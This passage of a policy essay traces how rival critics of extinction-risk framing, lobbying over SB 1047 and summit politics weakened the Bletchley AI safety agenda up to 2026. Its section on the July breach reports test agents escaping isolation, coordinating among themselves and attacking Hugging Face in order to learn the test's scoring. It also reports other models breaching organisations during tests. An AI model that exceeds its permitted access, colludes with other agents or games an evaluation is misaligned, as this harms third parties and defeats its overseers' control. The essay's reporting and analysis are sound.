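Mensch thought the real near-term danger was AI's influence over how people think and vote, and he pointed out that the executives giving the warnings also controlled the tools with that influence. Yann LeCun had raised a similar concern in 2023. Indian and French voters have good reason to worry about depending on two or three American chatbots. But Mensch sells an alternative to those chatbots, so his warning served his business, as Altman's and Amodei's warnings may have served theirs. The same chatbot could also be capable of swaying an election and helping to make a weapon, and an independent regulator could test it for both.

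### Safety advocates try another message

Some safety advocates had meanwhile concluded that warning of extinction was a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Their employers include the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks.

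They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this format forced people to choose between risks.

Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers state in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

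The exact ranking may be unreliable. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and the same could happen to any theme with only three messages. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than campaigning. In focus groups, people worried about losing their jobs to AI but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and few connected the worry to politics.

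Even so, the result makes one version of the distraction argument harder to believe. If Americans find jobs far more compelling than extinction when they have to choose, extinction warnings have probably not distracted them from jobs. The survey does not show whether the warnings distracted ministers.

By the spring of 2026 safety advocates were arguing over what to do about this. A San Francisco protest that March against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, wanted the movement to ally with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He blamed all these problems on a few unaccountable investors and executives having too much power. Ethics critics had been making a very similar argument since 2023.

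Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a movement that took up every grievance about AI would end up dropping existential risk. Stopping a data centre or protecting children from chatbots may be popular without making a frontier model any safer. He also feared that a badly run popular campaign would waste the credibility of the movement's experts, which he saw as its best asset. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, thought that advocates who refused to take "side roads" were making no progress anyway.

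Leicht's worry is serious, because a coalition tends to win what most of its members want. But some measures, such as independent audits or making developers liable for harm, would serve both purposes. Advocates could build broader support around these without claiming that a law on chatbots for children would stop a bioweapon.

The movement also became associated with violence. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. PauseAI, a campaign group whose public forum he had used, condemned the attack.

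### The July breach

The most concrete evidence about loss of control so far came from an accident on 11–13 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's open models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

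Several of the critics' earlier claims look weaker after this. Anne Bouverot had said before the Paris summit that there was "no evidence" of loss of control. In November 2025 Mohamed El Louadi, a Tunis academic, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI, and that chatbots' habit of flattering users showed deference rather than the dangerous pursuit of goals. Andreessen had stressed that AI is not alive, but OpenAI's agents did not need to be alive to attack an outside company. Whatever was going on inside them, they coordinated the attack without being asked to, because it was useful for a goal they had been given.

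El Louadi also cited slowing gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as evidence against the warnings. He found that yearly gains had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had risen almost fivefold, and he took this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, even if the models keep improving at other things.

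The breach supports the modest claim that developers can lose control of present systems, which governments at Bletchley had treated as a danger of future ones. It does not show that AI is likely to cause extinction. OpenAI contained the agents, investigators could reconstruct what had happened, and breaking into one company is very far from overpowering humanity.

The breach also fits part of the ethics critics' case. Gebru and her co-authors had insisted in their 2023 reply that companies, not machines, should answer for what AI does. OpenAI designed the test, and Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell was working when she signed the reply, suffered the damage. An ethics critic can therefore treat the breach as a present harm for which a company is responsible, and demand liability without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

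The evidence is mixed for open-source advocates. The agents came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, so closed development does not guarantee safety. But OpenAI could stop the agents once it found them, and the developer of a model that others had downloaded could not have done so.

### Pauses and promises

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause in some of the company's riskier training. The company's models had breached other organisations during tests. Employees of AI companies addressed the speed of AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Few people at the leading labs had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

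These pauses count against the claim that talk of danger is mainly marketing, because delaying a product costs the company money. They do not refute the fear of regulatory capture, because a company that decides when to stop and restart is still setting its own rules.

Governments could also cite the pauses as an argument against regulation. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the next summit, welcomed the American companies' decision to slow down. He said it was good that they were building in some protection themselves, given how a serious failure would damage their reputations. He wanted companies to set most of the standards for trustworthy AI. But concern for reputation had not prevented the July breach, and pausing after an accident does not show that a company will pause to prevent another.

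Washington moved towards voluntary controls. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is unenforceable. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. His vice-president had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The White House was now discussing the subject again, but it was still averse to binding rules.

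### France changes course

The French government's change is the best documented. In February, Macron's speech in New Delhi was about AI independence and strategic autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. In June, at the G7 meeting he hosted, he urged democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek. On 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online, and wrote afterwards that AI posed "real risks" to collective security. His post appears in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

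Macron said everyone had committed to independent public assessment of the most advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and holding developers responsible. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also commits its signatories to making advanced AI "widely available to all", so it combines a safety agenda with the main demand of developing countries.

*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that developers are also supposed to test their models for misuse and loss of control and be able to interrupt them. Less than two years earlier, Macron's envoy had left loss of control off the Paris programme.

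The July breach cannot fully explain the change, because Macron was already calling for joint regulation in June. By then, the American restrictions on Anthropic's models had given France another reason to want international rules. A country that depends on foreign models benefits from independent tests of them, whether its main fear is an accident or the dependence itself.

Mistral also signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nine months after Mensch dismissed extreme risks as science fiction, his company endorsed precautions against one of them. Mistral may have changed its view, or it may have found it hard to refuse a request from the French president. Signing committed it to little. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked any means of enforcement, and Libnanews reports that the French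 presidency specified neither a timetable nor penalties.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, immediately alongside a UN agency's annual conference on the uses of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the delegate in charge. The budget is six million francs, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence.

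Rösti's main aims were to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies and to make progress in international cooperation, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. He planned to invite the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state, to make discussions more concrete. He hoped for a joint declaration that governments could develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

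Swiss legislators from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to go further by putting global AI risks at the centre of the summit and aiming for verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. That November, one of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government had hesitated but then recommended accepting their motion. He wanted independent laboratories to test models and an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. These proposals are close to the original Bletchley agenda, with more emphasis on rules, and would be difficult to combine with Rösti's wish to keep regulation minimal.

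Alanoca and Okolo, critics who focus on present harms, want civil-society groups to help design the event's agenda. They also want financial and visa support for participants who could not otherwise reach the host city, one of the world's most expensive.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, proposes a permanent secretariat and two tracks. In Lucia Velasco's earlier version of the plan, the countries and companies that lead in AI would work on the safety of advanced systems, while a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. This would protect safety talks from the dilution that Miailhe feared in New Delhi. But a country such as Kenya, which took part in the Bletchley summit, might be left out of discussions of catastrophic risk unless the organisers gave countries without frontier models some way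 to take part in the smaller group.

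## Why opposed critics reinforced one another, and how much it mattered

By the time of the Paris summit, ethics critics, open-source advocates, accelerationists and several governments had all argued against putting extinction first. They disagreed about what should come first instead, and most of them had never planned anything together. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer developed the idea of a discourse coalition in the 1990s to describe groups whose members repeat the same story about a problem without necessarily sharing interests, values or a plan. *Discourse, framing and narrative*, an article that compares ways of studying policy, quotes his definition of such a coalition as a set of "story lines", the people who tell them, and the practices in which they do so.

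In one of his cases, *Acid rain in Great Britain*, Hajer (1995) examined the British government's stubborn denial that emissions from its coal-fired power stations were damaging the environment abroad. The phrase "acid rain" is shorthand for a simple story in which smoke from one country kills fish and trees in another. A chemist, a forester and an angler can all repeat it without checking one another's evidence. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers also end up on the same side for different reasons, but his theory is about who gains from a rule, while Hajer's idea also covers people who gain nothing and would hate the result.

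The critics' combined argument was roughly that extinction is science fiction, that big companies profit from the fear of it, and that governments should turn to the real issue. Each camp could decide for itself whether that issue was biased algorithms, American dominance, closed models or slow growth. The coalition was loose, and few of its members made all three claims. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit, made the claim about science fiction, while JD Vance made the one about big companies and never argued that the risk was small.

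The concept describes a pattern but does not explain it, because people can reach the same opinion independently. To show that the critics helped one another, we need to know how. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who compared manifestos from three camps, say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or other channels. They leave the question to researchers who can interview the people involved. The critics could plausibly have helped one another in four ways, and the documents support some much better than others.

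### Shared premises, opposite conclusions

Many of the critics agreed that the danger is speculative and that warnings about it serve the leading companies. A government that accepted both premises could still either regulate the systems already in use, as ethics critics wanted, or regulate nothing new, as Marc Andreessen preferred. The best evidence that the premises helped both camps would be an example of someone who took them from one camp and drew the other's conclusion.

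In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called fears for human existence exaggerated. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), it also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. It wanted the government to rebalance towards boosting opportunities while tackling near-term security and societal risks. Antoniou's *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024) adds that the committee thought too much emphasis on safety would lead to missed opportunities. An investor could welcome the advice about opportunities, and an ethics critic the advice about societal risks. But despite its concerns about exaggeration and capture, the committee wanted to strengthen the Bletchley agenda's main tool, safety testing, by making tests mandatory for high-risk models,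 which went further than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley.

The French AI commission started from similar premises a month later and concluded that France needed open models and room for new companies. In 2023, the pro-business critics Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar had called the UK's emphasis on existential risk "misguided". Woollacott's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quotes their hope that future summits might even focus on how to "accelerate AI innovation and adoption". British trade unions had criticised the same emphasis because they wanted more protection for workers.

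These texts show only that the rival camps made similar arguments, since none of these people cited a rival camp as the source of a premise. The shared premises could still have helped both sides. A minister who heard from both a trade union and an investor that extinction was a distraction might well have found the claim more believable because the two agreed on so little else.

The ethics critics may have hurt their own cause by dismissing the extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now, because it widens the range of things that could go wrong. If so, critics who persuaded a government that the warnings were hype also removed one of its reasons to regulate. They could reply that a law motivated by fear of rogue machines may do little for a worker fired by an algorithm.

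### Borrowed credibility

Lobbyists are more persuasive when they can attribute an argument to a scholar or to a politician from the other side. Several citations from August 2024 show them doing this in the fight over SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk.

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author. She complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Ethics critics had raised almost the same concerns since 2023. Lofgren also feared that developers would stop releasing open models and that companies would leave California. Her letter therefore combined the ethics critics'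 arguments with those of open-source advocates and business groups.

Lofgren cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to support her claim that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. They had found too little research to establish how much risk open models add, not that the risk was small. Their paper was also limited to open models, while SB 1047 covered closed ones too. In her other three footnotes, Lofgren cited a Commerce Department report, a Google blog post and a news article. She did not cite Gebru, Bender or the AI Now Institute.

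Business groups cited the letter. Two days later CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news outlet, reprinted her sentence about demonstrable risks. The Chamber opposed SB 1047 and could now quote a Democrat who objected that the bill did too little about discrimination.

A group of House members then used nearly the same sentence, in a passage that The Nation (2024) quoted. The Nation conceded that the bill did not focus on many other AI risks. But it corrected the members' claim, which Lofgren had also made, that companies would have to follow official guidance that did not yet exist. The bill only required companies to consider such guidance.

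Other lobbyists cited the politicians more for their authority than for their concern about present harms. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, told Governor Newsom that it shared the concerns of Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another Californian Democrat, about the bill's "vast scope", but it did not mention discrimination. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight groups quoted eight House members from California, but chose a passage saying it was unreasonable to expect developers to control their users.

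The eight groups also cited a scientific study which concluded that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". They cited it just after dismissing the danger that somebody would use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The study is a poor answer to that danger, because a terrorist does not need a model that learns by itself. The groups added that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such case.

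Newsom drew a contrast like Lofgren's when he vetoed SB 1047. He first praised other proposals that dealt with "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. He did not name Lofgren or any scholar, so he may have reached this view without them. His list of current risks also included threats to critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 covered. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data.

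We can therefore trace one argument from researchers who study open models to Lofgren, a Democratic politician, and trace her complaint about neglected harms from her letter to a business lobby. The link from the ethics critics is weaker. Lofgren used their examples, but discrimination and deepfakes had been in the news for years, so she could have found them elsewhere. Vance cited no scholars in Paris either, so we can show only that his arguments resembled those of several camps.

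### Agreeing on what to reject

Critics need much less agreement to oppose a policy than to design its replacement. Joint statements whose signatories condemned an approach but wanted different laws would be evidence that this helped them. The clearest case is Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness, which ethics critics, Meta scientists and an a16z investor all signed without endorsing a law.

NetChoice and its allies wrote in their letter that they came "from across the ideological spectrum", but most of them were industry bodies or free-market groups, and none was a well-known ethics organisation. It is not very surprising that these opponents of regulation could work together.

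Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of DAIR, MIRI and Andreessen suggests why it was so hard to agree on a replacement. They find that each camp treats the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. DAIR is closer to MIRI than to Andreessen in defending the right to refuse to build harmful technology, but it regards MIRI's fears as a distraction.

Opposed groups sometimes agree on a programme. *Christians, Feminists, Liberals, Socialists, Workers and Employers* examines an "unusual discourse coalition" in the Netherlands. All the groups in the title agreed to introduce a "life-course perspective" into social security, so that the system would anticipate how people prefer to divide their time between work, care, education and leisure. The idea was broad enough for employers and feminists to see different benefits in it. "Openness" was similarly broad in the AI debate, since it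 could mean public scrutiny to an ethics critic and cheaper models to a start-up.

Other alliances can agree just as easily on what they reject. In 2025 safety advocates, ethics critics, unions and Republican governors all opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws without agreeing on which laws states should pass. This kind of agreement favors the status quo, so it helped defeat the ban as well as SB 1047.

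### One label for several opponents

A shared label can make two opposing groups look like one. Evidence of this would be an official who used a single name for AI safety and AI ethics and, because that led them to treat the two as one, made a decision that damaged both.

Andreessen's manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that it associates critics with Luddites and communists, whatever their concerns. But the manifesto was not government policy, and when American officials objected to both camps' concerns in the Paris statement, they changed very little of its text.

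The Trump administration provides better evidence. Kraus suggests that Republicans' suspicion of the term "AI safety" may lead the administration to distrust any discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it is politically sensitive. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers shows how this could happen. It covers tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves, but also touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change. In its AI Action Plan, the White House complained about vague codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas".

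Still, officials could tell the subjects apart when they wanted to. The renamed American institute, for example, kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. The label probably did less damage to technical testing than to international agreements that covered many subjects.

Some ethics critics and scholars also treated their opponents as one group. Bareis and colleagues place Andreessen, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom together in the longtermist movement. They also write that Andreessen's and Thiel's close ties to Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking". This is hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris, or with Andreessen's attacks on that agenda. Gebru and Torres are more careful in their TESCREAL thesis, claiming only that these people share a vision of the future. Readers who believed Bareis and colleagues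 might help Andreessen by fighting safety advocates in the hope of weakening him.

### An invented vote

Ethics critics could win the argument against the safety agenda and still not get the policy they wanted. Suppose a hypothetical parliament has 100 members, of whom 30 are safety advocates, 30 are ethics critics and 40 are accelerationists. The members first vote on whether to drop the safety agenda, and then choose between light regulation and strict rules on present harms.

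| Vote | Safety advocates (30) | Ethics critics (30) | Accelerationists (40) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the safety agenda? | No | Yes | Yes | Dropped, 70 to 30 |
| Light regulation or present-harm rules, if safety advocates abstain | Abstain | Present-harm rules | Light regulation | Light regulation wins, 40 to 30 |
| The same choice, if safety advocates back the rules | Present-harm rules | Present-harm rules | Light regulation | Light regulation loses, 40 to 60 |

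The ethics critics are on the winning side of the first vote, but they need help to win the second. If 11 of the 30 safety advocates vote with them and the rest abstain, the rules pass by 41 to 40. Safety advocates may refuse out of resentment, or because the accelerationists offer them something in return for abstaining, such as strict tests for frontier models. The ethics critics could avoid this problem by agreeing with the safety advocates, before the first vote, to support both programmes. Together they would win each vote by 60 to 40.

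A deal would have a downside for the ethics critics if they are right that the safety agenda takes up time and money needed to address present harms. They would then have to decide whether sharing a legislator's attention was better than getting none. In the 2025 fight over state laws, many safety advocates did join the ethics critics, and Congress left the states free to regulate.

The first vote also shows why it is hard to blame the ethics critics for the result. If they had abstained, the accelerationists would still have defeated the safety agenda by 40 to 30, so the ethics critics could have saved it only by voting for it. They caused its defeat if we compare what they did with voting for the agenda, but not if we compare it with abstaining. It seems unfair to blame campaigners against biased algorithms for failing to promote somebody else's cause.

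Governments do not vote in three distinct blocs, and the example leaves out everything that might explain why there were so many accelerationists. Several of the possible causes have nothing to do with the critics' arguments.

### Interests, elections and DeepSeek

If the critics' arguments weakened the Bletchley agenda, governments should have changed course only after hearing them. France is the best test because it hosted the summit where catastrophic risk disappeared from the leaders' statement.

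Kraus points out that France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models about 18 months before it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules in late 2023. In between, ChatGPT had set off both public alarm and a rush of investment, and Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023. Mistral's Cédric O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. The three governments wrote in their joint paper that they wanted European companies to carry "our voice and values in the global race of AI".

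The ethics critics are very unlikely to have caused this turn, because they wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. The three governments also did not need to call extinction science fiction, since they mainly argued for regulating uses of AI instead of models.

Open-source advocates had more influence, since LeCun and Mensch both sat on the French AI commission. Argument and interest can't be separated in this case, because Mensch ran the company that France wanted to protect. But openness also suited older French policy. Pouget notes that Macron had promoted it in AI since at least 2018 and had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China.

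France had already moved frontier risks down its list of priorities by July 2024, when Pouget was writing. Donald Trump won the US election that November, so his victory cannot explain the French turn. In January 2025, when the French had been planning their summit for months, the performance of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors, and Nvidia's shares suffered record losses. Kraus reports that an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek may have made delegates more worried about falling behind, but Bouverot's decision to leave loss of control off the programme did not depend on it.

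The American race with China also predated DeepSeek. In autumn 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that surpasses people at every task. Joe Biden had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Yet he also discussed AI with Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to limit its role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Competition with China therefore did not force Washington to abandon cooperation.

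The election mattered much more for what happened after the Paris programme was settled. Under Biden, the United States had been one of the agenda's main sponsors. It obtained the company promises on which the G7 largely based its code of conduct, and introduced the UN General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement and told delegates that safety was not the subject. Kraus thinks other leaders may have hesitated to promote AI policies that Trump disliked while also dealing with his tariffs and threats to annex Canada and Greenland.

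The election helped the accelerationists, several of whom got jobs in the White House. But the result is little evidence of how persuasive they were, because hardly anyone had voted on whether AI might escape human control. They had influence after January 2025 mainly because they held office or had access to people who did.

If governments had accepted the critics' distraction argument, they would have moved their effort from extinction to present harms. In most places they cut back on both. Kraus finds no use of the word "safety" in the G7 leaders' AI statement of June 2025, which omits both AI-powered biological threats and deepfake fraud. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, the sort of law that ethics critics wanted. France had been questioning the directive well before Trump's election. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies promised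 to help limit AI's risks to elections. Their pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

A general wish for growth and fewer rules explains this pattern much better than the distraction argument. Ministers who wanted investment had reason to stop talking about both bias and extinction. AI companies were also earning substantial revenue by then, and OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Kraus thinks that AI's evident benefits made lobbying against regulation easier.

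California is a partial exception. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk and signed others on deepfakes, which roughly follows the priorities of the distraction argument. But a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on the same subject as the one he had vetoed.

The critics seem to have affected how governments justified abandoning the safety agenda more than whether they abandoned it. French officials would probably have protected Mistral and promoted openness anyway, and Trump's officials would have opposed regulation without LeCun's arguments. Respected experts who called the danger hypothetical made those choices easier to defend. The clearest case of direct influence on policy is SB 1047, parts of which Wiener rewrote to meet open-source advocates' objections. The ethics critics seem to have contributed least to the agenda's decline, since many of them wanted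 testing to continue and governments usually adopted their criticism of extinction warnings without the regulation they asked for.

### What survived

The agenda also declined less than the summit declarations suggest. The table takes its four parts in turn.

| Part of the agenda | What remained in 2026 | What it had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | A second International AI Safety Report, in February | A prominent place at the summits |
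| Government testing | The British and American institutes, under new names | In Britain, work on bias; in both countries, the word "safety" |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary frameworks, and a legal duty in California to publish them | The shared thresholds for severe risk that governments had hoped to propose by the Paris summit |
| International cooperation, including with China | Summit declarations that China signs, and joint work between some testing institutes | Any mention of catastrophic risk in the Paris and New Delhi declarations |

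Governments gave up safety language and time on the summit programme much more readily than they gave up safety institutions. This fits the view that the critics mainly influenced how people talked. *Discourse Coalitions*, a glossary entry on Hajer's work, explains that a coalition imposes its story by building it into institutions. The critics' story dominated the Paris summit, but nobody rebuilt the institutes around it. British officials were still testing models for dangerous capabilities two weeks after French officials dismissed some of those dangers as science fiction.

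New projects also appeared after Paris. In August 2025, Kraus listed an agreement between the Canadian and British institutes, a first dialogue on AI between the UK and China, and the "Singapore Consensus" on priorities for safety research, but he considered such examples increasingly the exception. He wrote this before the breach of Hugging Face and before Macron's Paris Call of November 2026, in which governments and companies returned to testing for loss of control.

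The EU's AI Act was never part of the Bletchley agenda, but it matters here too. Ursula von der Leyen had repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bareis and colleagues report that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a leading safety advocate, became chair of a group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. At the time, France was preparing its summit and playing down catastrophic risk.

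In the United States, the states went furthest in regulating AI. With SB 53, California wrote into law part of what companies had promised in Seoul. Most state laws deal with present harms, so they are more a success for ethics critics than a continuation of the Bletchley agenda. Kraus counts 18 new laws in California alone. Such counts are only a rough guide, because some laws are narrow and Trump has ordered the justice department to challenge others in court. But Republican states wanted rules too. Texas passed a law on responsible AI and Utah passed one on mental health chatbots, although the party that governs both had tried to stop states from regulating AI.
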